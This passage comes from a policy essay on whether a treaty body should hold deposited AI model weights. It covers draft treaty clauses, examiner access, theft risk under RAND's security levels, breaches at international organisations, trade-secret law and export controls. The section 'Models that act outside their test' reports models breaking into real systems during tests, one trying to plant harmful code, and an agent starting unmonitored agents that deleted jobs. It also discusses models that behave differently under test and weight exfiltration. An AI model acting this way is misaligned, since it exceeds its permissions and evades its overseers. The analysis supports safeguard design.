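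### Whether "information" includes weights

Under Article X, the technical body may not filter or withhold information from the United States and China. The draft doesn't define "information". If the word includes weights, depositing them with the technical body also means giving them to both governments.

The clause can reasonably be read to cover the checkpoints, because the technical body would receive them and they are plainly relevant to compliance. Checkpoints are not among its examples, which are declarations, reports, monitoring data, inspection results and registers, but the clause states that the list isn't complete.

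The argument against is stronger, though the text could support either side. Article XIII deals specifically with access to models, and lawyers generally let a specific rule prevail over a general one. The examples in Article X are all records or measurements, so the list's final phrase, "any other information relevant to compliance", probably means more material of that kind. The draft also uses "checkpoints" when it means weights. And if both governments received the weights anyway, Article XIII would deny access to every party except the two most able to exploit it.

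Even on the narrower reading, the United States and China would learn a lot. Article XIII allows the technical body to give parties a summary of test results, but Article X requires it to give these two governments everything it generates, which would seem to include full transcripts. Transcripts from tests of State A's model could contain working advice on pathogens, the prompts that produced it, and enough replies to help train a rival model.

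*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same clauses on checkpoints and tests but no comparable duty to pass everything to two governments. Its agency could share information about a declared training run only after finding a violation, and would then have to give every party enough to judge the matter for itself. A suspicious state might still argue that it couldn't judge without testing the model, but that dispute would arise only after the agency had found a violation.

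Scher and colleagues published a shorter version in the proceedings of a 2026 conference. It refers readers to the full paper for the articles and shows no changes to them, so the question remains open. A real treaty could settle it with two sentences. One would bar the treaty body from passing on weights or anything from which somebody could reconstruct them. The other would apply a rule that intelligence agencies use among themselves, under which nobody may pass on shared material without permission from the agency that supplied it. Scher and colleagues mention this rule as a possible model for protecting secrets revealed during checks on researchers.

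The two versions also differ in how independent the custodian would be. In the earlier one, the agency answers to a council of 15 states that decides most questions by majority. In the later draft, the council starts with only the United States and China, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. If State A were one of these two, it could apparently veto a test of its own model after depositing the weights. If it were any other country, the two leading AI powers would control the body that held its model.

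### What possession adds to the findings

Assuming that the treaty body is independent and has the legal right to run its own tests, a deposit would affect the seven findings as follows:

| Finding | What a deposit adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Right model | A file that matches the registered hash | Proof that the developer uses this file |
| 2. Behaviour on agreed tests | Secret questions and replies that the host can't alter | Little |
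| 3. Capability after serious elicitation | Time, unrestricted fine-tuning and later attempts | Certainty that the examiners tried the best methods |
| 4. Hidden objectives or concealment | New tests as methods improve | A reliable test, and realistic conditions of use |
| 5. Training history | A fixed end point against which to compare re-run training | Data, code and earlier checkpoints |
| 6. No undeclared copy or model | Nothing | Evidence from outside the weights |
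| 7. Repeatable test | The same weights, software and tests in one place | Working hardware in later years |

The main advantage of central deposit for State B's complaint is that examiners would have more time. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had at most 144 person-hours on site. Ten examiners working for three months at the treaty body would have about 4,800, and could use them whenever they had an idea to test. They could fine-tune the model on one set of examples, see that it still gave poor answers, and start again from the original weights the next day. During a visit, a failed attempt leaves examiners less time to try anything else.

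Examiners would also no longer depend on the host's machines. Scher and Thiergart note that effective evaluation may involve repeated experiments and fine-tuning, with direct access to the weights to prevent tampering. At the treaty body, examiners could run the model with their own program, so they would know that nobody had added an instruction to their prompts. As in an enclave, State A's developer would not see their worked answers.

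But if nobody from State A were watching, State A could more easily claim that the examiners had taught the model the answers. Duplicate custody is a good way to settle such a dispute, because the developer has an identical file. The treaty body could give State A's experts the prompts, training examples and random numbers, and they could repeat the test on the developer's copy. This would reveal those test questions, so the treaty body might do it only on appeal.

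The deposit also lets examiners retest a model when their methods improve. Scher and colleagues point out that a new way of prompting may make an old model perform much better on an important test. Suppose the examiners clear State A's model in 2027, and in 2029 a new method gets the same model to give help that the treaty forbids. With a deposit, they would find this out even if the developer had deleted its copy. The treaty should settle in advance whether the later result counts as a past violation by State A or only requires it to act from then on. Otherwise State A would have no reason to leave the weights in the store after the model was cleared.

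Taking custody of the weights could make it harder to detect a model that behaves differently under test. Such a model may recognise a test more easily on an isolated machine with no real users than on the developer's live service. Examiners could make the test more realistic by replaying recorded conversations, but the developer would have to supply them, and many would contain customers' private information.

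Much of this is also possible in an enclave at the treaty body. The practical difference is who approves each new program. If State A must approve them, the treaty body mostly gains secure storage. The examiners get the full benefit only if they can run new programs without State A's consent, which is what State A has most reason to fear.

### What possession cannot show

A developer could register and deposit a weaker model than the one it uses, and the deposit would still match its registered hash. The examiners can check for this by comparing the deposited model with the public service, as a visiting team could, but they can do it every month. If the two models gave clearly different answers to 1% of prompts, 300 random prompts would probably reveal the difference, though a real comparison would need more because rounding can make even identical models answer differently.

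If State A's laboratories or armed forces keep the stronger model for internal use, there is no public service to compare. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies might notice a much more capable model's effects on a country's economy or armed forces, but that two important uses, cyber operations and further AI development, may be hard to detect.

Deposits also go out of date. If the developer updates its model every month, a copy deposited in March no longer matches the model customers use in April. The treaty could require a new deposit with each release. Storage would be easy, since 12 versions of State A's model take up only 12 terabytes, but each deposit would need its own transfer, hash check and keys. A less burdensome rule would require a new deposit only after more than a set amount of further training, but a small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's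 refusals.

Holding the weights can help the treaty body confirm training records, though it does not help with undeclared copies. Scher and Thiergart describe re-running part of the training and comparing the hash of the result with the hash of the model in use. If the treaty body held the final weights, examiners could repeat the last stretch of training and check whether this produced the same file, provided that State A also supplied the data, the code and an earlier checkpoint.

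### Sealing in place

If State A refuses to let the weights leave the country, the treaty body could still take custody of a copy by sealing it in place. The developer would put the encrypted weights in a safe at its own site, the treaty body would add seals and cameras, and several holders would each keep part of the key. Running that copy would require both the key and the file, which State A would have, so neither State A nor the key holders could run it alone.

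The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on similar equipment at nuclear sites, including more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to agency figures quoted by Scher and colleagues. A seal on a drive shows only whether anyone has opened that copy since it was sealed.

A sealed copy would preserve the evidence nearly as well as a central deposit and would spare State A the risk of theft from a foreign store. The examiners would have to travel to use it, and the host's machines would again be a problem unless the examiners brought their own or used an enclave. The treaty would need a deadline for opening the safe, since State A could otherwise delay a test for months. Scher and colleagues' draft gives a host 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, and the same limit could apply to a sealed copy.

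Sealing a spare copy leaves the developer free to run the others. If the treaty restricts how State A uses the model, the treaty body has to control the live copies as well. Scher and Thiergart write that the body must know about every running copy and that the agreed oversight must apply to each one. Their preferred approach, keeping the weights in a few monitored locations, would need security strong enough to stop even the developer's own staff and government from taking them out. Developers may build much of this security anyway to prevent theft, but other countries would have to be able to verify it.

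In 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated central deposit as moderately feasible and expected it to take one to five years. They were less confident about the alternatives. Encrypting the weights for certain chips is open to doubts about chip security. Restricting what most of the world's AI chips can run would work only if very few chips escaped the restrictions. A more speculative idea is to run one layer of the model in a monitored data centre and the rest anywhere, so that every use would pass through the monitored layer. This would fail if the developer could reproduce that layer.

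Even a busy public service sends out little data in a day compared with the size of the model. If State A's service sent 10 million replies a day, each 2,000 characters long, it would send about 20 gigabytes. If the data centre's outgoing connections could carry no more than this, extracting one terabyte would take at least 50 days, even if the thief replaced every reply with weights. A thief who could hide weights in only 1% of the traffic would need nearly 14 years. Compressing the weights would shorten these times. Somebody could also carry out a drive, so the treaty body would have to monitor the building's exits as well as its network connections.

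These measures leave State A in physical possession of the model, and in a crisis State A could expel the inspectors and cut the seals. It would still need the key to use the spare copy in the safe, but the live copies are decrypted whenever they run. If the treaty body's cameras transmit to an office abroad, the treaty body would know within minutes that State A had taken back control. But it would then have no copy to examine, and State A could use the model as it liked.

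## Theft, leaks and accidents at a central store

If State A expelled the inspectors, a treaty body that stored its own copy of the weights could still examine the model. But that copy would give thieves a second target, in a building that State A neither owns nor guards. The examiners could also cause harm by accident, because they would be running a dangerous model with its safeguards off.

### The five security levels

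Discussions of weight theft usually rely on a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute. They interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. They sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources, then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the class of attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop.

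| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of what it requires | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access logs, multifactor login | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled staff | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard | Two |
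| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use | Four |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters | Eight |

The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed about the two highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible in 2024.

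State A would still have to plan for SL5, because if its model can do what State B alleges, a capable state may well assign its best people to steal it.

A high security rating at one site doesn't protect copies held elsewhere. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including finding a less secure copy. If State A's developer reaches SL4 and the treaty body only SL3, a criminal syndicate still can't easily steal the model, but a state agency can target the treaty body's copy instead.

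### Where developers and public facilities stand

Developers don't publish their security level (SL) ratings, so most figures are estimates. Thiergart, co-leader of an industry task force on SL5, said in the May 2025 talk *Security* that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much lower. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

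Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes protections meant to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. They do not cover state programmes that target the company, about ten other groups with comparable means, or "sophisticated insiders", which includes anyone with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next edition, Anthropic believes that no leading developer can yet stop the attackers not covered.

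Progress beyond this level is slow. In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October, it reported in its online safety roadmap that it had prototyped doing its main work under extreme security, though without physical security to match, and that it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. A broader programme to harden the company's systems has a target date of July 2027.

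Attackers are improving too. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that AI lets attackers work faster and on more targets with fewer resources. RAND's classes depend on what an attacker can do, so defences that met SL3 in 2024 may not meet it now.

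No treaty store exists, so there is no security to rate. The nearest thing to a public facility is probably the classified computing that Amazon runs for the American government, where Anthropic already provides a version of its models for national security work. Users need at least a secret clearance and must work on accredited networks. RAND's requirements for SL5 include protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, so such a facility may already meet part of the standard. A treaty body couldn't simply copy the facility, because the body has no clearance system or intelligence service of its own.

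Unlike a state, a treaty body also couldn't threaten to retaliate against a thief. It could only complain to its members, one of which may be the thief. When *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry and government what would most improve AI security, the top answer was a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems.

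On the other hand, the treaty body has no customers, so a store that only runs tests could disconnect its machines from the start. RAND wants SL5 weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies in production use, and those copies are the ones that still need new technology. With enough money and a capable host country, the store could plausibly be more secure than the developers it serves.

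The host country matters because RAND's list of threats includes armed break-ins and military takeover. RAND also warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets.

### What one more copy adds

RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered. The first was Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in 2023, soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Both leaks came from people outside the developer who had a legitimate copy, as a treaty body would.

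A simple calculation shows how a central store changes the odds. The figures are purely illustrative. Suppose six developers each have a 5% chance of losing their model to a thief in a given year. A store holding copies of all six has a 2% chance, a thief who gets in takes everything, and the chances are independent. Without the store, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

and with it

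1 − 0.95⁶ × 0.98 ≈ 0.28

The store therefore hardly changes the chance that something goes wrong, but it increases how much a thief gets. Each model can now be stolen from two places, so its yearly risk rises from 5% to 6.9% (1 − 0.95 × 0.98). Across six models, the expected number stolen each year rises from 0.30 to about 0.41.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one theft | Expected models stolen | Chance of losing all six |
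|---|---|---|---|
| Developers hold the only copies | 26% | 0.30 | 1 in 64 million |
| Developers and the store both hold copies | 28% | 0.41 | 2% |
| Only the store holds copies | 2% | 0.12 | 2% |

Exclusive custody leads to the fewest expected thefts because it removes the six weaker targets. But developers also lose the use of their models, which nobody would accept for a product with paying customers.

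The results are sensitive to the 2%. If the store were only as secure as a developer, duplicate custody would raise the expected number to 0.59, almost double the figure without a store, and exclusive custody would do no better than leaving the models where they were. Thieves also have more reason to attack a store that holds six models than a company that holds one, so the store's risk could be higher than a developer's even if its defences were better.

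The assumption of independence matters most for the last column. Developers buy many of the same chips and much of the same software, so one flaw could expose all six. If the chance of that were 1% each year, the store would raise the probability of losing every model from about 1% to about 3%.

The treaty body could put each model in a separate store. If the stores were independent, this would nearly eliminate the risk of losing all six at once, but the expected number stolen would stay at 0.41 and the chance of at least one theft would rise to 35%. Taking fewer deposits would help more. If the store held only the disputed model, the expected number stolen would be about 0.32, barely above the level without a store.

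### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are unusually large for a secret, so a defender can slow a theft by limiting how much data leaves the building. State A's terabyte is 8 trillion bits, which would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to copy out over a connection of one gigabit per second. If the building's equipment allowed only 10 gigabytes out per day, the same theft would take 100 days.

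*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains why a cap on the data leaving a data centre is attractive. If only 10 gigabytes leave, no thief can have taken more than that over the network, so the defender doesn't have to guess how the attack will work.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes how a thief can hide stolen data among a model's replies, helped by the very large number of requests that customers make. The size of the weights and the predictable form of the model's output help the defender.

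A treaty store would have almost no such traffic. A session of 1,000 long replies comes to four megabytes, so the examiners could run two sessions a day and stay under a daily cap of 10 megabytes. Sending out a terabyte at the cap would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years.

Thieves can compress the weights before sending them out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies this and still recommends strict upload limits as one of the simplest and most effective defences. If a thief could reduce State A's file to a tenth of its size, the 100 days would become ten and the 274 years would become about 27.

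Defenders can also use compression. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reports that ordinary text compresses much more readily than weights, so a data centre could compress its replies and further lower its cap on outgoing data. The paper also suggests having the most capable models answer only short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text. A treaty body may not need these measures if its experts read the replies inside the building.

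Some of RAND's experts considered caps extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The harm to legitimate use matters little for a store without customers, but the critics are partly right about effectiveness, since a cap can't stop somebody from carrying a drive out of the building.

A cap also doesn't protect small secrets. RAND points out that a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts fit together, is small enough for an engineer to carry out in their head. The treaty body's own test questions would also fit under any practical cap.

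Finally, the delay only helps if somebody notices the theft before it ends. RAND cites research finding that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years, and by that standard a 100-day delay offers little protection.

### What has happened to international organisations

No international body has held anything like a set of model weights, but several have held secrets that states wanted, and some of those states breached the bodies' security.

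The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, had little equipment of its own and relied on member states for experts and intelligence. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. According to the *Washington Post*, American operatives had hidden listening equipment in the commission's remote monitoring system without telling its leaders. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the reports badly damaged the commission's standing. That December, the Security Council replaced it with a body whose inspectors were UN employees rather than experts lent by governments.

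This precedent is more worrying for a central store than an ordinary burglary, because the treaty body would need AI chips, test software and specialists. Most of these would come from the two or three countries most interested in the deposited weights.

In April 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian officers in The Hague, next to the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The boot of their hired car held equipment for breaking into the organisation's wireless network. The OPCW was then working on the nerve-agent poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, which Britain blamed on Russia. The Dutch stopped the operation before it succeeded and expelled the men. The OPCW depended on its host country's intelligence service to stop the attack, which is another reason to choose the host carefully.

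In 2019, intruders got into dozens of UN servers in Geneva and Vienna through a software flaw that the maker had already issued a fix for. The New Humanitarian, a news organisation, revealed the break-in the following January and cited an estimate that the intruders had taken about 400 gigabytes. That is two-fifths the size of State A's model. The UN had not told the public, or many of the staff whose data was at risk. A deposit agreement should therefore include a duty to tell the depositor about any suspected breach within hours.

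There have been others:

- **International Atomic Energy Agency, 2012.** Hackers published experts' contact details from an old server that the agency said it had already shut down, a good example of RAND's forgotten copy.
- **International Committee of the Red Cross, 2021–22.** Intruders reached data on more than 515,000 vulnerable people and stayed in the system for 70 days before the organisation noticed.
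- **International Criminal Court, 2023 and 2025.** The court described the first attack as espionage and reported a second "sophisticated and targeted" one less than two years later.

These cases mostly involved ordinary office networks connected to the internet, and an isolated vault would be much harder to enter. They are better evidence about the institutions, which had modest budgets, slow repairs and powerful enemies. The public record may also understate the problem. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

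### Staff who also owe loyalty to a state

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious risk, though many disagreed about exotic attacks. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job among the methods. In 2022, Dutch intelligence stopped a Russian officer who had spent years building a false Brazilian identity and was about to start an internship at the International Criminal Court.

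The UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from any government. An honest employee will follow this rule, but one with family at home may have little choice but to comply if their government makes a demand. Another state can't tell from an employee's oath whether they would give in.

Screening employees is harder for a treaty body than for a company or a state. Thiergart notes that American AI companies rely heavily on foreign engineers and that US security clearance is too slow for them. A treaty body would have the same difficulty with every employee, because each one is foreign to most of the members. If it asked employees' home governments to vouch for them, it would be relying on the governments it was worried about.

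Limiting how many people have access to the weights would help protect them. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, though others considered this unnecessary or impractical. Ten people could examine the weights within that limit, but engineers, guards and administrators would have to work without access.

Rivalry between treaty members can help prevent insider theft. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to its weights, but two employees of one company are more likely to be friends and may be reluctant to report each other. In a treaty store, the second person could come from a rival country that would gain nothing from the theft and would be eager to report it.

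Such pairs protect the file better than they protect what people learn from it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) warned that some valuable techniques can leak through a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. An examiner with white-box access might see such techniques every day. State A could insist that nobody from State B work on its deposit, just as states may reject individual nuclear inspectors. State B would then have to trust a result that none of its people helped produce. As a compromise, State B's experts could write tests and read the model's replies while others handled the weights.

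### Models that act outside their test

The examiners may also lose control of a model while testing it. In 2026, several models caused or tried to cause real damage during tests, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking, and an error in an outside contractor's test environment gave the models access to the internet.

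Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, this time in a test where the models had been given internet access on purpose. According to rud.is, the institute ran one challenge 122 times with several models over four days in late July. In ten of the runs, a model acted on its own against real targets. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation because of its hacking ability, took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a model tried to get harmful code into a public software project.

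Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue unintended aims, from "very low" to "low". Rud.is adds that the company did so as a precaution, although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low".

The 8% figure comes from one hacking challenge, run without safeguards and with internet access, so it isn't a basis for predicting accidents at a central store. But the incidents happened to a leading developer's contractor and to one of the world's most experienced public testing bodies, and a new treaty body would probably have less practice than either.

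It would also have to work with safeguards off, so its main protection would be to keep the test machines off every outside network. This would limit testing of State A's model very little, because experts can judge advice about pathogens without letting the model contact anyone. A dispute about hacking ability would be harder to settle this way. Examiners could build an imitation of the internet, but a model might behave differently if it detected the imitation.

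Isolating the store wouldn't fully protect it either, because a model could attack the machines that host it. Gekker and colleagues list such attacks among the threats that developers should start to study now. Thiergart argues that people should treat advanced models as a new kind of insider, and that no design could contain a superintelligent one indefinitely. In May 2025 she thought that human-level AI might be less than two years away and that superintelligence could follow within a few years, so a store built to last should have defenses against much more capable models. A low cap on outgoing data would at least slow a model trying to copy itself out, as it would a human thief.

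According to Rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster of sensitive machines. The agent started other agents that the company's monitoring did not cover, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

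The same mistake at a central store could destroy evidence. Under duplicate custody, the developer could supply the file again if it still had a copy and was willing to cooperate, but under exclusive custody the loss might be permanent. The treaty body could keep a backup in another building, but it would then have to guard that copy too.

Logs can also fail without anyone noticing. From May 2025 to April 2026, according to rud.is, traffic from about 50,000 contractors reached Anthropic's models without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the record of what they would have caught. A later review of saved conversations found no worrying misuse. State A would want the treaty body to test its access log regularly by deliberately making unauthorised requests and checking that each one appeared.

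### How quickly stolen weights lose value

Supporters of a central store can argue that a theft or leak would matter less than it seems, because AI models go out of date quickly and several companies publish weights for models not far behind the best. If anyone can download an equally capable model a few months later, a thief gains only a few months' head start.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the gap averaged about three months. Rud.is wrote in August 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, was as capable as Mythos 5. That would imply a gap of about two months, because Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but stronger filters, had been publicly available since June.

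Scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, suggest a wider gap. In September, GLM-5.3 scored 45 on the company's general index and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 53. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 later that month. These differences don't convert neatly into months, and a new model release can widen the gap overnight.

Thieves can also copy a model by training another one on its replies. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. If this method worked well enough, few thieves would try to steal weights from a central store. But developers are trying to stop it, and according to rud.is, Anthropic expects stealing weights to become more attractive as other ways of copying models are closed off.

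The argument from short shelf life is fairly good for an ordinary commercial model. A short shelf life also makes old deposits safer to keep than new ones. If a treaty body held State A's model for five years so that it could repeat the test, it would take most of its risk in the first months.

This argument is much weaker for the models a treaty body would most want to examine. General scores are weak evidence of a particular dangerous skill. Open-weight models might match State A's model at programming within three months and still lack its knowledge of viruses, especially if the developer trained it on specialised data that nobody else has. Three months may also be enough for a thief to get instructions for a weapon, which remain useful after a better model appears.

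A successful treaty would make the problem worse. If it stopped developers from publishing models above the limit on biological-weapons capability, open-weight models could not legally catch up with State A's, and the stolen copy would remain unusual for as long as the treaty held. The copy would also remain unusual for longer if all the leading developers slowed down, because the best model in the world in 2027 might still be close to the best in 2030.

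A thief can also train the stolen weights further. If the examiners have already fine-tuned the stolen copy to remove its refusals, the thief won't have to.

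## Objections from developers and governments

If a model's weights leaked from a central store, the developer would lose a very valuable secret and probably couldn't make the treaty body pay for the loss. It might therefore refuse to deposit them even if the store were better guarded than its own data centre. The developer's government might also refuse, because its export and secrecy laws may forbid sending the weights abroad or showing them to foreigners.

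### Trade secrets as property

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because rivals don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable care to protect. The weights of a leading model easily qualify. Unlike a patent, which protects an invention that anyone can read about, a trade secret loses its legal protection once it becomes public. After a leak, the developer could still use its own copy but would have little left to sell that others couldn't get for free.

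The leading American case on secrets submitted to a regulator is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Monsanto had spent more than $23 million on safety data that it gave the Environmental Protection Agency to register pesticides. Federal law let the agency use the data when it considered rivals' applications, and publish some of it. Monsanto argued that this violated the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation.

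The Court agreed that trade secrets are property. Whether the government had taken them depended on what the law promised when Monsanto handed over the data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised at the time | Would using or disclosing it be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | Secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, if it broke that promise |
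| After September 1978 | Use and disclosure on stated terms | No, if the agency kept to the terms |

In the last period, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell its products. Even where there was a taking, the Court would not block the disclosure, and Monsanto could only claim compensation afterwards.

Developers would have a fairly weak claim to compensation under an American law that required them to deposit a new model's weights before release and spelled out who would have access. Their claim would be stronger if the law applied to models already on the market, since they released those models without agreeing to any deposit. A treaty could hardly leave out a promise of secrecy, and that promise would make the government more likely to owe compensation if it later disclosed the weights.

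The Court has since limited how far the government can rely on a company's consent. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government cited *Monsanto* to defend a programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. The Court rejected the comparison because selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government may grant growers in exchange for their property. A model that can help design a pathogen seems more like the pesticides in *Monsanto* than like raisins, but no court has ruled on this.

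Inspections are less likely than deposits to count as takings. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court indicated that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings when the government requires them in return for a permit. An on-site review fits this description much better than a permanent copy in another country.

None of these cases involved a foreign recipient. If Congress ordered a developer to deposit its weights with a treaty body abroad, the developer could sue the US government over the order. But if a spy later stole the weights from the treaty body, the government could argue that the spy had taken the property and that it owed the developer nothing.

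The 1998 US law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect lets companies sue the US government in American courts if the convention's international inspectors take their property or cause them harm. A similar clause would be the best answer to the trade-secret objection, although taxpayers would carry the risk. Developers in other countries would need their own governments to pass equivalent laws.

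### A remedy when the treaty body has immunity

Without such a law, the developer would have to bring its claim against the treaty body itself. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so that no member can pressure them through its own judges. A 1946 convention protects the United Nations from every kind of legal process unless it waives its immunity.

The convention also requires the UN to provide some other way to settle private claims, but claimants can't rely on this. In 2010, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed nearly 10,000 people. The UN refused to consider the victims' claims for compensation. In 2016, an American appeals court upheld the UN's immunity, ruling that it applied even if the UN had failed to provide another way to settle claims.

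In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court allowed suits against some international organisations over their commercial activities, unless their founding treaties give them more protection. This would probably not help a developer sue an AI treaty body, because checking compliance with a treaty isn't a commercial activity.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty's organisation is not liable when its staff breach confidentiality. The director-general may waive an employee's immunity in a serious case, and a special commission hears disputes between the organisation and a member state, but a company can't bring a case there. This may be tolerable when inspectors spend a few days in a chemical plant, but it is much harder to defend when an organisation stores a company's most valuable asset, its model weights, for years.

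One answer is insurance. Suppose a model would cost $1 billion to replace and the store has a 2% chance of losing it in a year, to reuse the earlier illustrative figure. A premium that covered only the expected loss would be $20 million a year, more than the American testing centre's budget. For a three-month deposit, it would be about $5 million. Insurers may also refuse the risk, because the most likely thief is a state. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required stand-alone cyber policies in its market to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks.

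A compensation fund could cover losses that insurers won't. The international oil pollution funds collect a levy from companies that receive oil by sea and pay victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance isn't enough. States and developers could contribute to a similar fund for deposited models.

Under duplicate custody, the developer and the treaty body hold identical files, so the fund could not tell from a stolen copy which of them it came from. To distinguish the copies, the developer could change the last digits of a few thousand weights in the deposited one, with no noticeable effect on the model, and register the hashes of both versions. A stolen copy with those changes could then be traced to the treaty body. A thief could erase the mark by rounding the weights, so the treaty would also need a default rule, such as paying half the loss when nobody can establish the source.

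Someone also has to value the loss. The cost of training is fairly easy to document, but the developer would probably claim years of lost profits. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* sent disputes between companies over payment for data to binding arbitration, and a treaty body could agree to arbitration in every deposit contract. The panel could sit in private to protect the remaining secrets. A developer usually can't seize an international organisation's assets, so an award would be worth much more if there were a fund set aside to pay it.

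These measures could cover most of a developer's financial loss, but they would not address a government's fear of what a rival might do with the model.

### When showing weights to an examiner is an export

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign national access to model weights is probably such a release.

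If export controls covered model weights, a foreign examiner who read them at an American developer's office could receive an export even if no file left the building. Most of a treaty body's staff would be foreign to the country they were inspecting, so the export-control objection applies to white-box visits as well as to a central deposit.

It is harder to treat a query as a release of technology, because a person who sends a prompt to a hosted model sees only the reply, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The government could answer that a rival can train its own model on the replies. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the export rules exclude compiled software from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

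Encryption can also keep a transfer outside export rules. Since 2016, sending unclassified technology abroad has not counted as an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to a set standard and nobody deliberately stores it in an arms-embargoed country. Because passing on the key can count as an export, an American developer might be able to store an encrypted copy with the treaty body without a licence if it kept the key, but would probably need a licence to give the body the ability to run the model.

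The legal risk would fall mainly on the developer. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a 2011 BIS opinion on cloud providers whose foreign technicians can reach customers' controlled data. BIS advised that the provider needs no deemed-export licences for those technicians because it isn't the exporter. A treaty body that only stored weights might claim the same treatment, but the developer that sent them could not.

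### American controls from 2025 to 2026

These rules matter only when the government has put a model under control, and American policy on that has changed repeatedly:

| Date | Measure | Effect on models |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | BIS creates control entry 4E091 | Exporting the most advanced secret weights requires a licence |
| May 2025 | BIS stops enforcing the rule | The entry has no practical effect |
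| 12 June 2026 | Commerce Department writes to Anthropic | Foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 requires a licence |
| 26 June 2026 | Second letter | Listed organisations may use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June 2026 | Third letter | The licence requirement ends for both models |
| 19 November 2026 | New BIS rule takes effect | Entry 4E091 disappears from the regulations |

The 2025 export control from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) covered only models whose developers kept the weights secret. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, and BIS believed no existing model had reached it. Exports to any country required a licence.

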